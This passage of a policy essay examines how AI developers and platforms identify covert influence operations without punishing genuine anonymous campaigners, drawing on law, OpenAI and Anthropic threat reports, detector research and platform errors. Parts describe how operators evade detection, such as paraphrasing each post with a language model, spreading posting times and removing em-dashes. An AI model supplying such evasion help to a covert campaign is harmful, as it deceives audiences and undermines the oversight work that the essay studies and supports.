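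An American company that secretly funds a residents' group to argue about a tariff probably breaks none of these laws, though some US states require reports on such campaigns. Developers that ban this astroturfing are enforcing a standard of honesty that the law mostly does not require.

### The United Nations reports

International human rights law also protects speech from governments, but the UN's experts have addressed companies more directly than American courts have. In a 2015 report to the Human Rights Council, David Kaye, then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued that anonymity deserves strong protection because it lets people form and share opinions without interference. Any state restriction on it must be set out in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Kaye opposed blanket bans and rules that make people identify themselves before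 using online services, and he urged companies to permit anonymous communication.

Kaye's successor, Irene Khan, reported on disinformation in 2021, describing it as false information that people spread intentionally to cause serious social harm. She warned that governments were using vague disinformation laws to punish journalists and opponents. She also told states not to sponsor disinformation, and criticised platforms for unclear rules and poor remedies for users. Neither her report nor Kaye's binds AI developers, but together they suggest a reasonable standard. A developer should not ban someone just for hiding their name, and if it does ban someone, it should be able to say what harm or deception it found.

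### When a private company makes the decision

People were arguing about private limits on anonymous political speech before the First Amendment existed. In 1787 a supporter of the proposed US Constitution warned that agents of foreign enemies would fill the newspapers with objections to it. The *Massachusetts Centinel* then refused to print essays against the Constitution unless the authors left their names. Critics called this an attack on press freedom, and Justice Thomas cited their protests in *McIntyre* as evidence that the founders valued anonymity. Justice Scalia replied that the government had played no part, but conceded that the critics had a point because the policy applied to only one side. A developer that demanded more openness from its own country's adversaries could be criticised for the same reason.

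The legal position changes if officials are behind the ban. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike, though they may try to persuade them. But it is hard for a banned user to prove that officials caused the ban. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a month later, people whose posts platforms had restricted lost because they could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own judgement, had caused those restrictions.

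Disclosing user data raises a similar problem. If officials order a developer to identify the members of a political group, the group can invoke *NAACP v. Alabama*. If the developer volunteers the names in a referral, the members may suffer the same reprisals, but the case is much harder to apply because no official compelled the disclosure.

### Does a hidden principal wrong the audience?

The best argument for disclosure is that listeners would weigh a message differently if they knew who was behind it. The Justice Department has defended FARA on this ground, saying that the public should be able to evaluate an agent's activities "in light of their associations" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)*, 2024).

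The fact that readers might weigh a message differently if they knew its source doesn't alone justify requiring disclosure. They might also weigh it differently if they knew the writer's religion or criminal record, but writers don't owe them that information. Knowing the source can even make readers' judgement worse. Stevens compared anonymous writing to law school exams, which professors often mark without knowing the student's name. Covington's *FARA A Guide for the Perplexed* (2026) calls the label that FARA requires "stigmatizing", and some readers would probably dismiss an accurate report on prison conditions if it carried that label.

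Knowing who is behind a message matters much more when the message is testimony. If fifty householders post that they cannot afford a new tariff, a reader learns that fifty households are struggling and cared enough to complain. If a rival energy supplier invented the householders and wrote all the posts, the reader learns neither of these things, even if every price in the posts is correct. A signed essay on the economics of the tariff would lose less of its value if its sponsor were revealed, because readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

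Scalia also argued that signatures discourage lies and dirty tricks. His examples included letters that Republicans had sent in the name of an "Action Committee for the Liberal Party". But the problem with those letters was the false name, and unsigned letters would have done less damage.

### Does compelled openness silence those with most to fear?

The NAACP's members are the clearest evidence that forced disclosure can put people in danger. The law could require disclosure in general and exempt people who are at risk. Scalia favoured this, and *Buckley* had already allowed an exemption for minor parties that could show a "reasonable probability" of threats, harassment or reprisals. McIntyre could not have used such an exemption, because she had meant to sign all her leaflets and nothing suggested that she feared anyone.

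An exemption that requires proof of likely reprisals can fail people who need it. The NAACP could point to past reprisals, but a new group may have none to show, and an exile may have to tell an official or a company about relatives at home to prove the danger. Many people would stay silent instead. A general right to secrecy would be easy for sponsors to abuse, because a company can always say that it fears a boycott. Fear of reprisals justifies hiding a vulnerable speaker's name but not inventing other speakers.

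That is enough to reconcile the two arguments in many cases. A dissident who writes under an obvious pseudonym stays safe, and readers know that the real name is withheld. A ministry that hires a firm to run accounts for fifty invented citizens gains no protection from doing so, and it deceives readers about who is behind the message and how many people support it. A developer can therefore forbid the ministry's campaign without requiring the dissident's name.

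The arguments cannot be fully reconciled for an exile group whose donors live under the government it criticises. Naming the donors could lead to their arrest, and ICNL warns that even reporting contact with a foreign dissident under FARA could endanger that person's life. But readers have a real interest in knowing whether the money came from frightened families or from a rival government's intelligence service. The group could say that it is withholding its donors' names for their safety. Readers would then know that information was missing, as they do with an unsigned leaflet, but they still could not tell which kind of donor it was, and the government at home would certainly suggest that it was a foreign intelligence service.

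The better default is probably to let the group keep the names secret if its speakers are real and it decides for itself what to say. The Justice Department used a similar test in March 2024, when it advised an American non-profit that a foreign grant did not require it to register. The foreign funder had no significant influence over the work, which served the non-profit's own objectives, and no foreign government directed it.

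## What can a developer see in an account, and what else could explain it?

To apply a test like this, a developer needs to know whether a group's speakers are real and who decides what they say. It has to infer both mainly from what users type and upload. This material can reveal much more than a public post, but much of it has an innocent explanation.

### What the developer sees and what the platform sees

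A social media platform can see how a message spreads. It knows when someone opened an account, where a Page's administrators are, which accounts post together and who responds, but it usually has to guess what the people behind the accounts intended. An AI developer may see the intention directly, because users ask its model to draft plans, translate their managers' orders and polish reports for clients. But to learn what happens to a text after it leaves Claude, Anthropic has to rely on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting.

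A campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister, shows how AI developers and social media platforms can each see only part of an operation. In mid-October 2025, the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign, and the model refused. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead only because the user returned at the end of the month with a status report to polish. The report mentioned a hashtag, which investigators then found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot beside memes that ChatGPT did not appear to have made. The user also wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The platforms didn't need to know about the plan to remove the accounts, and OpenAI could not watch anyone carry the plan out.

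Users also exaggerate, especially to clients. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes an operation, "VAGue Focus", whose operators claimed to use machine learning to find influential voices and to run fake social media campaigns. OpenAI could find only nine X accounts and one website.

A developer can also misread what happens outside its own service. In 2024 OpenAI placed a Russian operation known as "Stop News" in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because several British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its material. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later found that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) lowered the rating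 to Category Two. The original mistake exaggerated the operation's reach and made the websites' owners look like its willing partners.

### The "gray zone"

In the same report, OpenAI acknowledged that a "meaningful share" of threat activity falls into a "gray zone", where a request could be innocent or abusive depending on its context. Its examples were translating texts, modifying code and creating a website. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges.

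That is a sensible policy, but the statement covers only activity that OpenAI had already connected to threats. The error rate depends on how many ordinary users make the same requests and how often their patterns also look suspicious, and the statement includes neither number.

Some patterns are also much less conclusive than others. OpenAI banned a small set of accounts, probably in China, whose users wrote emails in the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. The emails invited American officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. The users worked mainland Chinese business hours, connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and wrote in the simplified characters used on the mainland. They also asked about the locations of US federal offices and how to install face-swapping software.

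OpenAI acknowledged that the requests sometimes resembled ordinary recruitment or software installation, and it could not tell whether anyone had sent the emails. It concluded that the fake corporate identity and the interest in geopolitics indicated "a possible intention for adversarial recruitment". The ban was probably right, given the vague job, the flattery and the rush to move each target to a video call. But a genuine Hong Kong consultancy with staff in Shenzhen would also keep the same working hours, use VPNs and write in simplified characters, so the case depends heavily on whether the firm was fake.

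### One investigation, from weak evidence to strong

In 2025 Argentine authorities arrested Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian accused of leading a cult. OpenAI later banned a group of ChatGPT users who were producing articles and comments in his defence. It named the operation "Trolling Stone" because some of the comments attacked the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone* for its coverage of Rudnev.

Supporters of an accused man may campaign for him sincerely. They can organise, hire help, criticise the courts and complain to a magazine without deceiving anyone. OpenAI does not say in what order its investigators made their findings, so this section takes them from weakest to strongest.

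**Location and language.** The users were very likely in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, with others probably in Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan prompted in English and the rest mainly in Russian, but they generated content in Argentinian Spanish. Any movement with followers in several countries might look like this. OpenAI connected the Pakistani activity to a for-hire business, but a sincere campaign can also hire a contractor.

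Users translated articles about the case from Russian. Some asked for text that would comply with Meta's guidelines, but a careful campaigner should also check a platform's rules. At least one article appeared online almost exactly as ChatGPT had written it, but without the em-dashes. OpenAI took this as an attempt to disguise the use of AI, which is probably correct, but many honest writers do the same.

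**Coordination.** Some users wrote comments on articles that others in the group had produced. One user's comments about Rudnev appeared under two Instagram names, below a *Rolling Stone* post about a musician. Other comments cited an article that seemed to refute the magazine. Its byline named an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, but a Russian-speaking member of the group had edited it with ChatGPT the day before publication. This is good evidence of a common effort, but the users could still be real supporters who shared a script and found a sympathetic journalist.

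The group supplied articles to six Facebook Pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. The Pages were all registered on 14 and 15 October 2025, and they mixed general news with pieces about Rudnev. Four displayed their administrators' locations, which were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan, yet one of these four, *El Horizonte*, gave an editorial address in Argentina. A sincere belief in Rudnev's innocence would not explain inventing an Argentine newsroom. Neither would exile, because exiles often run newspapers from abroad and have no need to pretend the newsroom is at home.

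The Pakistani user asked ChatGPT for help carrying out orders to post 20 times a day from each fake account and send daily progress updates. A Russian-speaking user asked for an English translation of a second set of instructions, apparently meant for a colleague of the Pakistani user, on how to make the fake accounts look convincing.

The instructions were the decisive evidence because they showed that the organisers were inventing supporters. They were persuasive partly because investigators had also found the group's comments online, which showed that the plan had been carried out. The comments alone might have come from real people. OpenAI summarises the instructions instead of quoting them, so outsiders have to trust its reading.

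Even with this evidence, readers cannot tell whether Rudnev, his followers or someone else commissioned the work, because OpenAI does not say who did. The instructions are direct evidence only against the users who handled them, and OpenAI does not set out separate evidence against each user it banned. A follower who translated one article out of conviction might have known nothing about fake accounts, like the unwitting staff of the Russian-run research centre in Latin America.

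### Common signals and their innocent explanations

Few accounts contain anything as explicit as those instructions. The table lists weaker signals from the two companies' threat reports, and other people whose accounts would show them. OpenAI described the operations "High Five" and "Uncle Spam" in its June 2025 report, and "No Bell", a probably Russian operation aimed at Africa, in February 2026.

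| Signal | A case in which it appeared | Who else does this |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting through a VPN | Users in Russia who promoted a fake think tank | Dissidents, travellers, staff whose employers require a VPN |
| Prompting in one language for output in another | Users in China who prompted in Chinese for posts by supposed Americans | Migrants, translators, exile groups writing for foreign readers |
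| Activity during office hours | "VAGue Focus", during the mainland Chinese working day | Anyone with a desk job in that time zone, which also covers Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines |
| Many short comments | "High Five", with comments of up to ten words about Philippine politics | Campaigners drafting sample replies, brand managers, researchers testing moderation software |
| Asking for text that sounds human or has no dashes | "No Bell", whose operator wanted the style of a human journalist | Students, copywriters, people writing in a second language |
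| Writing in assumed voices | "Uncle Spam", whose operators posed as US military veterans | Novelists, teachers, speechwriters |
| Monitoring political figures | The Russian-run radio operation, which tracked opposition politicians in the Central African Republic | Journalists, lobbyists, election observers |
| Working from a manager's talking points | "No Bell", whose operator pasted in a manager's edits and feedback | Press officers, campaign staff, junior reporters |

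A signal's value depends on how much more often operators show it than genuine users do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, expresses this as:

odds after seeing the signal = odds before × (share of operators who show it ÷ share of genuine users who show it)

For instance, if 60% of operators and 20% of genuine campaigners ask for bulk comments, the request triples the odds that a user is an operator, but it would not change the odds if both groups asked equally often.

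Combining weak signals can be misleading, because they often have the same cause. Three signals that each triple the odds would together multiply them by 27 only if they were independent. Suppose a Chinese exile prompts in Chinese, requests English posts and asks ChatGPT to make them sound natural. The exile does all three because they are writing for foreigners in a second language, so an investigator who counted them as separate evidence would be far too confident.

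Operators also learn which signals investigators use. Meta reported in 2022 that the people behind "Uncle Spam" typically posted during the Chinese working day. By 2025 they were asking ChatGPT for the best times to reach their audience, and OpenAI thought this might be a response to Meta's report. OpenAI also found a scam network asking for text without em-dashes after months of public discussion about dashes as a sign of AI writing. Honest users have less reason to follow threat reports, so they may keep showing a signal after operators have dropped it.

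### Why a VPN says little about users in China, Russia or Iran

OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China or Russia, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran. Dissidents and propaganda officials alike therefore have to get around the block, usually with a VPN, to use ChatGPT in Moscow or Claude in Tehran. Among users in those countries, the two shares in the formula are almost equal, so an investigator can learn very little from VPN use about whether someone is acting in bad faith.

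Dissidents have, if anything, more reason than state employees to hide their location, because their own governments may be watching them, and they may also be more careful. The Iranian state-aligned users whom Anthropic banned had registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, but they repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation. Some of their documents had an institution's branding in the footer. A dissident who never mentioned a city or an employer would look more evasive than these users did.

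A developer may still close a dissident's account for breaking its location rule, but it should not also count the VPN as evidence of an influence operation. OpenAI handled this fairly well in its June 2026 report. It attributed two Chinese groups' VPN use to the block and relied on other evidence to call the groups covert operations.

A request to hide one's nationality is somewhat more informative, but a Russian émigré who feared hostility might make the same request as the Russians who promoted the fake think tank. Unlike such an émigré, the operators also presented a false identity. One of them made the profile picture for "American Observer", a Telegram channel that OpenAI found posing as an American outlet.

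### Stronger evidence

Internal work reports are among the best evidence a developer can find, because they describe how an operation works and investigators can check the description. In an operation that OpenAI called "Sneer Review", users in China drafted a performance review that listed timelines, target platforms and account maintenance tasks. The network's behaviour on social media closely matched the review. One target was Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist falsely accused in a TikTok video of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI saw the operation generate 220 comments about Baloch, and the video displayed 199 comments.

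The match between the performance review and the activity of real TikTok accounts is stronger evidence than the review alone. Legitimate campaigns write performance reviews too, and a user might invent one for a novel or a training exercise, but an invented review would not match what a set of real accounts was doing.

An instruction to hide who is behind a text is strong evidence because few ordinary writers need to conceal that, though many have reasons to want natural prose. In one case, an operator used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with restrictions that kept both speeches from mentioning the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic linked the operator to UAE government officials. A public relations firm might also tell its writers to leave out a client's name, so such an instruction proves concealment but not that a state is involved or that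 the speakers are fake.

Exact text matches can show a developer where an account's output was posted. OpenAI found comments generated by a user linked to Rybar, the Russian media network, on several X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to it. In one set of four Telegram posts, the second quoted the first and the fourth quoted the third, but the same user had generated all four. Volunteers with a shared script could easily produce identical posts, but they would be much less likely to stage a conversation between apparent strangers.

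Long matches are more reliable than short ones, since two people can easily write "Well done, Mr President" independently. A match shows only that several accounts share a source, so investigators also need to examine the accounts themselves. In "High Five", the TikTok commenters had posted no videos, followed nobody and typically had zero to ten followers, while the Facebook commenters typically had no friends on the site. A few new or inactive accounts would be weak evidence of an operation, but it is hard to explain dozens of them posting one user's comments as the work of volunteers.

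Investigators can also check whether a named author exists. Many of the "No Bell" articles appeared under the name of Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of Godsin in Norway's national research repository or the university's library, and his photograph matched a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian networking site. A dissident may need a pseudonym, but that doesn't explain using another person's photograph and claiming a false doctorate.

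### Working out who is responsible

Evidence that an account is deceptive may reveal very little about whom its operator is working for. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fabricated news that favoured the Awami League, a party then out of power. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", which leaves little doubt about the deception. But Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or funded the work, and an enthusiastic supporter could have produced the same material.

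Developers build an attribution by combining clues about language, location, working hours, employers and documents, and then checking them against outside sources. Their confidence should depend on how many alternatives the combination rules out. The following cases run from no attribution to a confident one:

- **No attribution.** Korean-speaking users worked on malware at hours consistent with two East Asian time zones, and their methods overlapped with earlier reports about North Korean hackers. OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the activity. South Koreans speak the same language and share one of those time zones, so this caution was justified.
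- **A likely link to a state's interests.** One group in China used terms typical of the public security system, asked for pro-government content and described its accounts as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI judged that the group was probably supporting work aligned with the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but it could not identify the institution.
- **A named institution.** For the Iranian users, Anthropic had their own statements, branded documents and public sources that corroborated the roles of some of the people involved. It tied the accounts to three state-aligned propaganda bodies.
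- **High confidence in a government link.** In the UAE case, the operator's standing instructions for Claude named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work, and the operator also funded the network of accounts that spread it.

A user's own statement is useful but not enough by itself. A "Sneer Review" user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, and OpenAI reported the claim but said it had no independent evidence for it. People lie to chatbots, boast to them and write fiction with them, so a developer should treat such a claim as a lead to check.

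The companies say how sure they are, but not always why. In the Rudnev case, OpenAI called the Pakistani, Armenian and Uruguayan origins "very likely" and the Argentine and Kazakh ones only "likely", without explaining the difference. Readers can't check whether either judgement is right.

Agreement between two companies is most informative when each has evidence that the other lacks. Anthropic began its Kenyan investigation after a tip from OpenAI, so their suspicions were not independent, although Anthropic then examined the account for itself. "No Bell" also began with a tip, from Meta, but Meta and OpenAI each had evidence. Facebook listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine for some of the supposedly African news Pages, and OpenAI could see that the user who wrote the Pages' posts was passing on a manager's instructions in Russian.

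## How often are genuine campaigners mistaken for an operation?

When operations are rare, even an accurate detector flags far more genuine users than operators. The investigation that follows determines how many of those users lose their accounts. AI developers have not published that number, so most of the evidence comes from social media, where researchers can test detectors on public posts and platforms have admitted some of their mistakes.

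### Why rare operations produce many false flags

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 million accounts post about politics and that 1,000 of them belong to operations, a base rate of one in 10,000. A detector flags 90% of the operation accounts and 0.5% of the genuine ones. Human reviewers then examine every flagged account. They clear 99% of the genuine accounts and uphold the flags on 90% of the operation accounts.

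| Stage | Operation accounts | Genuine accounts | Share that belongs to operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | about 50,000 | 1.8% |
| Left after human review | 810 | about 500 | 62% |

The detector is right about 99.5% of genuine users. But with 10 million users, the other 0.5% is about 50,000 people, so under 2% of its flags are correct. Human review greatly improves the result, though if the company banned everyone left on the list, more than a third of its bans would still hit genuine users. For 95% of the bans to be correct, the reviewers would have to clear more than 99.9% of the innocent accounts the detector flagged.

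Reviewers also need to examine evidence the detector did not use. If the detector flags accounts for posting similar text, and reviewers mostly confirm that the text is similar, they might clear only 90% of the innocent accounts. The developer would then ban about 5,000 genuine users, and only 14% of its bans would be correct. A flag is a reason to investigate who runs the accounts, but it is very weak evidence that they are fake.

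The result also depends heavily on where the search starts. If a tip leads the company to 10,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to operations, the same detector produces 900 correct flags and only 45 false ones, so 95% are correct before anyone reviews them. AI developers sometimes start from tips, as Anthropic did in the Kenyan and Central African cases. Such investigations probably have a much lower error rate than a sweep of all political users would. But this works only if the tip is sound, and people who want to silence a critic can send false ones.

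### How coordination detectors work

Most research on finding operations looks for groups of accounts that behave alike. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, reviewed 122 papers on the subject. The most common methods build a network in four steps:

1. Choose the accounts to examine, such as the most active ones or everyone who used certain keywords.
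2. Link accounts that did the same thing, for example by sharing the same post, web address, hashtag or text. Many methods give rare items more weight, since two people who share an obscure article have more in common than two who share a viral video.
3. Remove the weak links. Some methods drop every link below a fixed strength, and many count only actions that fall close together in time. Researchers have used windows ranging from one second to more than a week.
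4. Run a clustering algorithm to find groups whose members have many strong links to each other.

These steps measure only similarity, so a detector would correctly label volunteers who post a shared script as coordinated. Someone still has to check whether the people behind the posts are genuine campaigners.

The settings affect who ends up in a cluster. Mannocci and colleagues found that researchers typically choose their cut-offs arbitrarily, and that a cut-off that suits one dataset may not suit another. Short time windows tend to catch tightly synchronised operations. Widening the window to catch operators who act more slowly also picks up more members of the public who are loosely reacting to each other or to the news.

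The methods for checking whether a group is authentic are worse than the methods for finding it. According to the survey, researchers had measured authenticity almost entirely by estimating how automated the accounts were. This misses paid staff who type every post by hand, and it can count against honest people who schedule their posts. In many studies, researchers also treat later suspensions by the platform as a sign that a group was harmful, so a mistaken suspension counts as confirmation.

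Mannocci and colleagues also found that authentic, spontaneous and harmless coordination is "completely unstudied". This gap is serious because nobody can say how unusual an operation's behaviour is without knowing how ordinary campaigners behave.

### Tests against genuine communities

The best-known attempt to fill this gap, *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (Vargas, Emami and Traynor, 2020), predates the wide use of language models. It compared ten campaigns from Twitter's archive of information operations with four genuine communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academics and a random set of users. The researchers chose politicians because they coordinate too. The classifier relied on patterns such as two accounts using the same hashtag within a minute to assess whether a community's activity on a given day or week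 looked like an operation.

Up to 98.5% of the classifier's flags were correct when it had seen earlier activity by the same campaigns and communities. With unfamiliar ones, only 60% of the flags from the best overall version were correct. When the researchers reduced operations to about one case in ten, the share of correct flags for weekly activity fell to 28%. On a real platform, operations are likely to be far rarer than one in ten.

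Vargas and colleagues looked at the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook a genuine community for an operation. Three had an obvious explanation. Members of Congress were responding to the 2019 State of the Union address on one day and to the president's declaration of a national emergency on another, and British members of Parliament were marking Remembrance Sunday on the third. The researchers could not link the other seven to any event. Elections and protests produce the same bursts of activity, and companies look hardest for operations at those times.

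Tools that judge single accounts had similar problems. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer, then the most popular tool among social scientists for identifying automated Twitter accounts. It scored each account from 0 to 1. They collected daily scores for three months for 4,134 accounts that others had already identified as human or automated, and adjusted the results to a population in which 15% of accounts were bots.

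With a cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier study had used, 41% of the accounts that Botometer flagged belonged to humans. In a sample of German politicians and bots, 76% did. Despite these false positives, the tool missed around 80% of the bots in the full dataset. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 wrongly flagged politicians by hand. Only one showed any automation, because she had set her Facebook posts to also appear on Twitter. Most of the others rarely posted.

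Botometer did much better with American politicians, so a developer that tested it only on them would have missed the problem. The results are old, and the tool's makers released an improved version in 2020. An automated account is also not the same as an influence operation. But the difference between the German and American results is a good reason to measure errors separately for each language, especially the languages of exile groups, which a company's investigators often don't read.

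### What newer studies add

Newer studies have more data and better comparisons, but they have not solved the problem of telling a genuine group from a fake one. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied standard methods to 4.5 million tweets from the first months of the war that began in October 2023. They kept only the strongest links, about one in 100,000 possible pairs of accounts, and found 11 coordinated groups with 541 members.

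The researchers then checked the claims in 191 posts that these groups had heavily amplified. Twelve were misleading, all from three of the groups. The other eight groups mainly engaged in political advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. A platform that banned all 11 groups for coordinating would have removed a good deal of ordinary political activity, judging by its content.

Elmas and colleagues did not establish whether the people behind those eight groups were genuine, so the groups can't be counted as false positives. Supporting a humanitarian cause doesn't show that a group is honest, because fake accounts can do that too. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) described a cluster of accounts that promoted what they said were donations for families in Gaza, and the researchers suspected deception. Another cluster in the same study appeared to be a marketing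 campaign. A shared schedule is also not enough to show that a group is an operation.

The choice of comparison group can reverse a finding. An earlier study had reported that thirteen states were deliberately coordinating their operations on Twitter. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis, using as a comparison group genuine users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. None of their 197 tests found statistically significant coordination between states. For instance, accounts run from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates seemed suspiciously linked to accounts run from Qatar, but they interacted no more than the genuine users' behaviour would predict.

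An investigator looking at a diaspora group should make the same kind of comparison. Its members will look strikingly similar to each other when compared with the average user, who rarely posts about the group's home country, but they may look quite ordinary among other people who care about the same war.

Results also vary widely between detectors. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) compared several on 26 labelled datasets and found that those using a single kind of signal performed very unevenly. Some achieved high precision only because they identified tiny groups or single accounts. The public therefore learns very little when a company quotes one accuracy figure for one detector.

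### Campaigns written with language models

Language models make the older signals much less useful, because an operator can have every message reworded for free. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measured the effect on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. They collected about a million messages from 195 real channels covering the 2025 conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran, then added fake channels, usually ten at a time. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for each fake channel as cover, and one or four more that promoted an invented story.

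Matching identical text worked perfectly when the fake channels copied each other, but did no better than chance when each channel posted its own paraphrase. Comparing posting times worked well if the channels posted within five minutes of each other and failed if they spread their posts over six hours. Comparing links failed if the operator left them out.

An operator can easily take all of these precautions, but volunteers who paste a script from their organisation's website have no reason to. Simple text matching may therefore now be more likely to catch honest campaigners than careful operators.

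Comparing posts by meaning worked far better than comparing them by wording. It identified every campaign that published four promotional posts per channel per day, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. The detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of the genuine channels when set to catch 80% of the fake ones.

The detector performed poorly on quieter campaigns. When each fake channel promoted the story once a day in its own style, catching 80% of the fake channels also meant flagging 16.6% of the genuine ones, or roughly 30 genuine channels for every eight fake ones caught. An analyst who checked only the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake channel.

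These errors were spread very unevenly across groups. The detector flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran and its allies and 29% of those that collected open-source intelligence, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared wording, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) during the war of June 2025 and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, the exact percentages mean little, but the results suggest that changing the method can change which side is wrongly flagged more often.

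Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute the pattern to how similar the channels in a community are. Channels that relay the same news agencies or repeat the same state media look coordinated even if nobody is directing them. Activists who share one organisation's material would probably look coordinated too.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which a language model wrote the genuine channels' posts too, and every detector failed. By their measure, the simulated genuine channels were about 40 times as similar to each other as the real ones, and the meaning-based detector wrongly flagged more than half of them. The simulation exaggerates the danger, since a single model wrote everything in response to the same news. But honest campaigners increasingly draft their posts with a few popular chatbots, which may make those posts harder to distinguish from an operation's.

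Some of the wrongly flagged channels in the simulation had seen the campaign's story and repeated it in their own words. On a real platform, these would be people an operation had persuaded, and a detector that compared only content could easily mistake these victims for the operation's staff.

An AI developer has one advantage here, because it can see the requests themselves. If a single user asks for fifty paraphrases of the same complaint, the developer can see that they have a common source without inferring it from their similarity.

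### Four cases from the platforms

Genuine campaigners have run into these problems on Facebook and Twitter, for a different reason each time.

Fake accounts ran "Resisters", one of the Pages that Facebook removed in July 2018. The Page had created an event for "No Unite the Right 2", a protest against a white nationalist rally in Washington that August. Five genuine Pages had joined as co-hosts and were posting details of transport and meeting places. Facebook deleted the event, although more than 600 people had said they would attend. Local activists objected that they were organising a real protest and that the fake Page had done little of the work.

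Facebook was right that the Page was fake, but it was wrong to treat the event as the Page's property after genuine groups had taken it up. It could have removed the fake host and left the event with the other five hosts. Facebook did contact those hosts' administrators, but by then the groups had lost their list of supporters, less than two weeks before the protest.

In the days before 4 June 2019, the thirtieth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, Twitter suspended many Chinese-language accounts that criticised the Chinese government. Users suspected that Beijing had organised mass complaints against the accounts. Twitter denied this and apologised. It said the suspensions were part of its routine work against spam, inauthentic behaviour and ban evasion, and that this work sometimes caught genuine users.

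If Twitter's account is correct, the dissidents could have been caught without anyone targeting them. Many of them hide their names or open new accounts after losing old ones, and a filter for spam or ban evasion could easily flag both. Twitter's failure was enforcing a general rule without adequately checking its effect on an obviously vulnerable group when that group most needed to speak.

In early June 2020, Tunisian journalists, bloggers and activists found that Facebook had deactivated their accounts. Reports at the time put the number at up to 60, including the account of the radio commentator Haythem El Mekki. Facebook blamed a technical error, which it did not explain, apologised and restored accounts.

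Around the same time, Facebook announced it had removed a large network run by a Tunisian public relations firm. The timing suggested that the journalists may have been caught up in that investigation, but Facebook's brief explanation did not establish a connection. Facebook's clearest failure was not explaining what it meant by "technical error", which could be a faulty classifier, accounts wrongly grouped into a network or an employee's mistake, each needing a different remedy.

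After war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, the authorities cut communications there, and Tigrayans abroad tried to draw attention to the violence. Campaign websites offered pre-written tweets that supporters could publish with a click, often addressed to politicians and international organisations. Many supporters opened Twitter accounts to take part. The Media Manipulation Casebook, a Harvard research project, studied both this campaign and a rival one by supporters of the Ethiopian government.

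New accounts that post identical political messages at the same time very closely match the standard description of a fake network. In this case, much of the activity came from real people who had joined Twitter because of the war. Both sides shared some misleading material, but that didn't make these people fake. The failure was more a misinterpretation than a single mistaken takedown. Critics could cite the identical posts as proof of a disinformation campaign, when the posts showed only that somebody had organised the people sharing them.

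Better detection would not have prevented all four problems. Facebook correctly identified the fake Page in Washington, and anyone could see that the Tigrayan posts were coordinated. In both cases, the difficulty was deciding what followed from those facts.

### When someone causes the mistake on purpose

An opponent can also try to make a platform punish a genuine user. OpenAI's February 2026 report on China's "cyber special operations" includes unusually detailed claims about this. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement mentioned over 100 tactics in status reports, and several of these tactics used platforms' own rules against dissidents.

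The operation against Hui Bo used thousands of complaints about his replies on X. According to the user, operators also created dozens of accounts that looked like Hui's, so that people who searched for him would find the copies first. OpenAI found accounts on X that had his name and picture but were not his. It also found five apparent imitations of him on Bluesky, a rival service, all created on 5 December 2024. The user had described a plan to take dissidents' usernames on Bluesky before the dissidents could move there.

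Operators also fabricated evidence. The user suggested that some false reports came with AI-generated "screenshots" of supposed violations. In another case, a Chinese security official reportedly said that operators had forged documents from a US county court and presented them to a social media company, hoping it would take material down. The official said they had not followed through, but thought the attempt showed potential.

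OpenAI could match some of these claims to public evidence, such as the imitation accounts, but only the platforms have the complaint records. The user said that some dissidents had lost their accounts, but people exaggerate in reports to their superiors. Hui's restricted account was still active at the end of November 2025. So were the accounts of Li Ying, a well-known dissident who posts as "Teacher Li", and a pro-Taiwan user whom the operators said they had attacked with more than 50 fake accounts.

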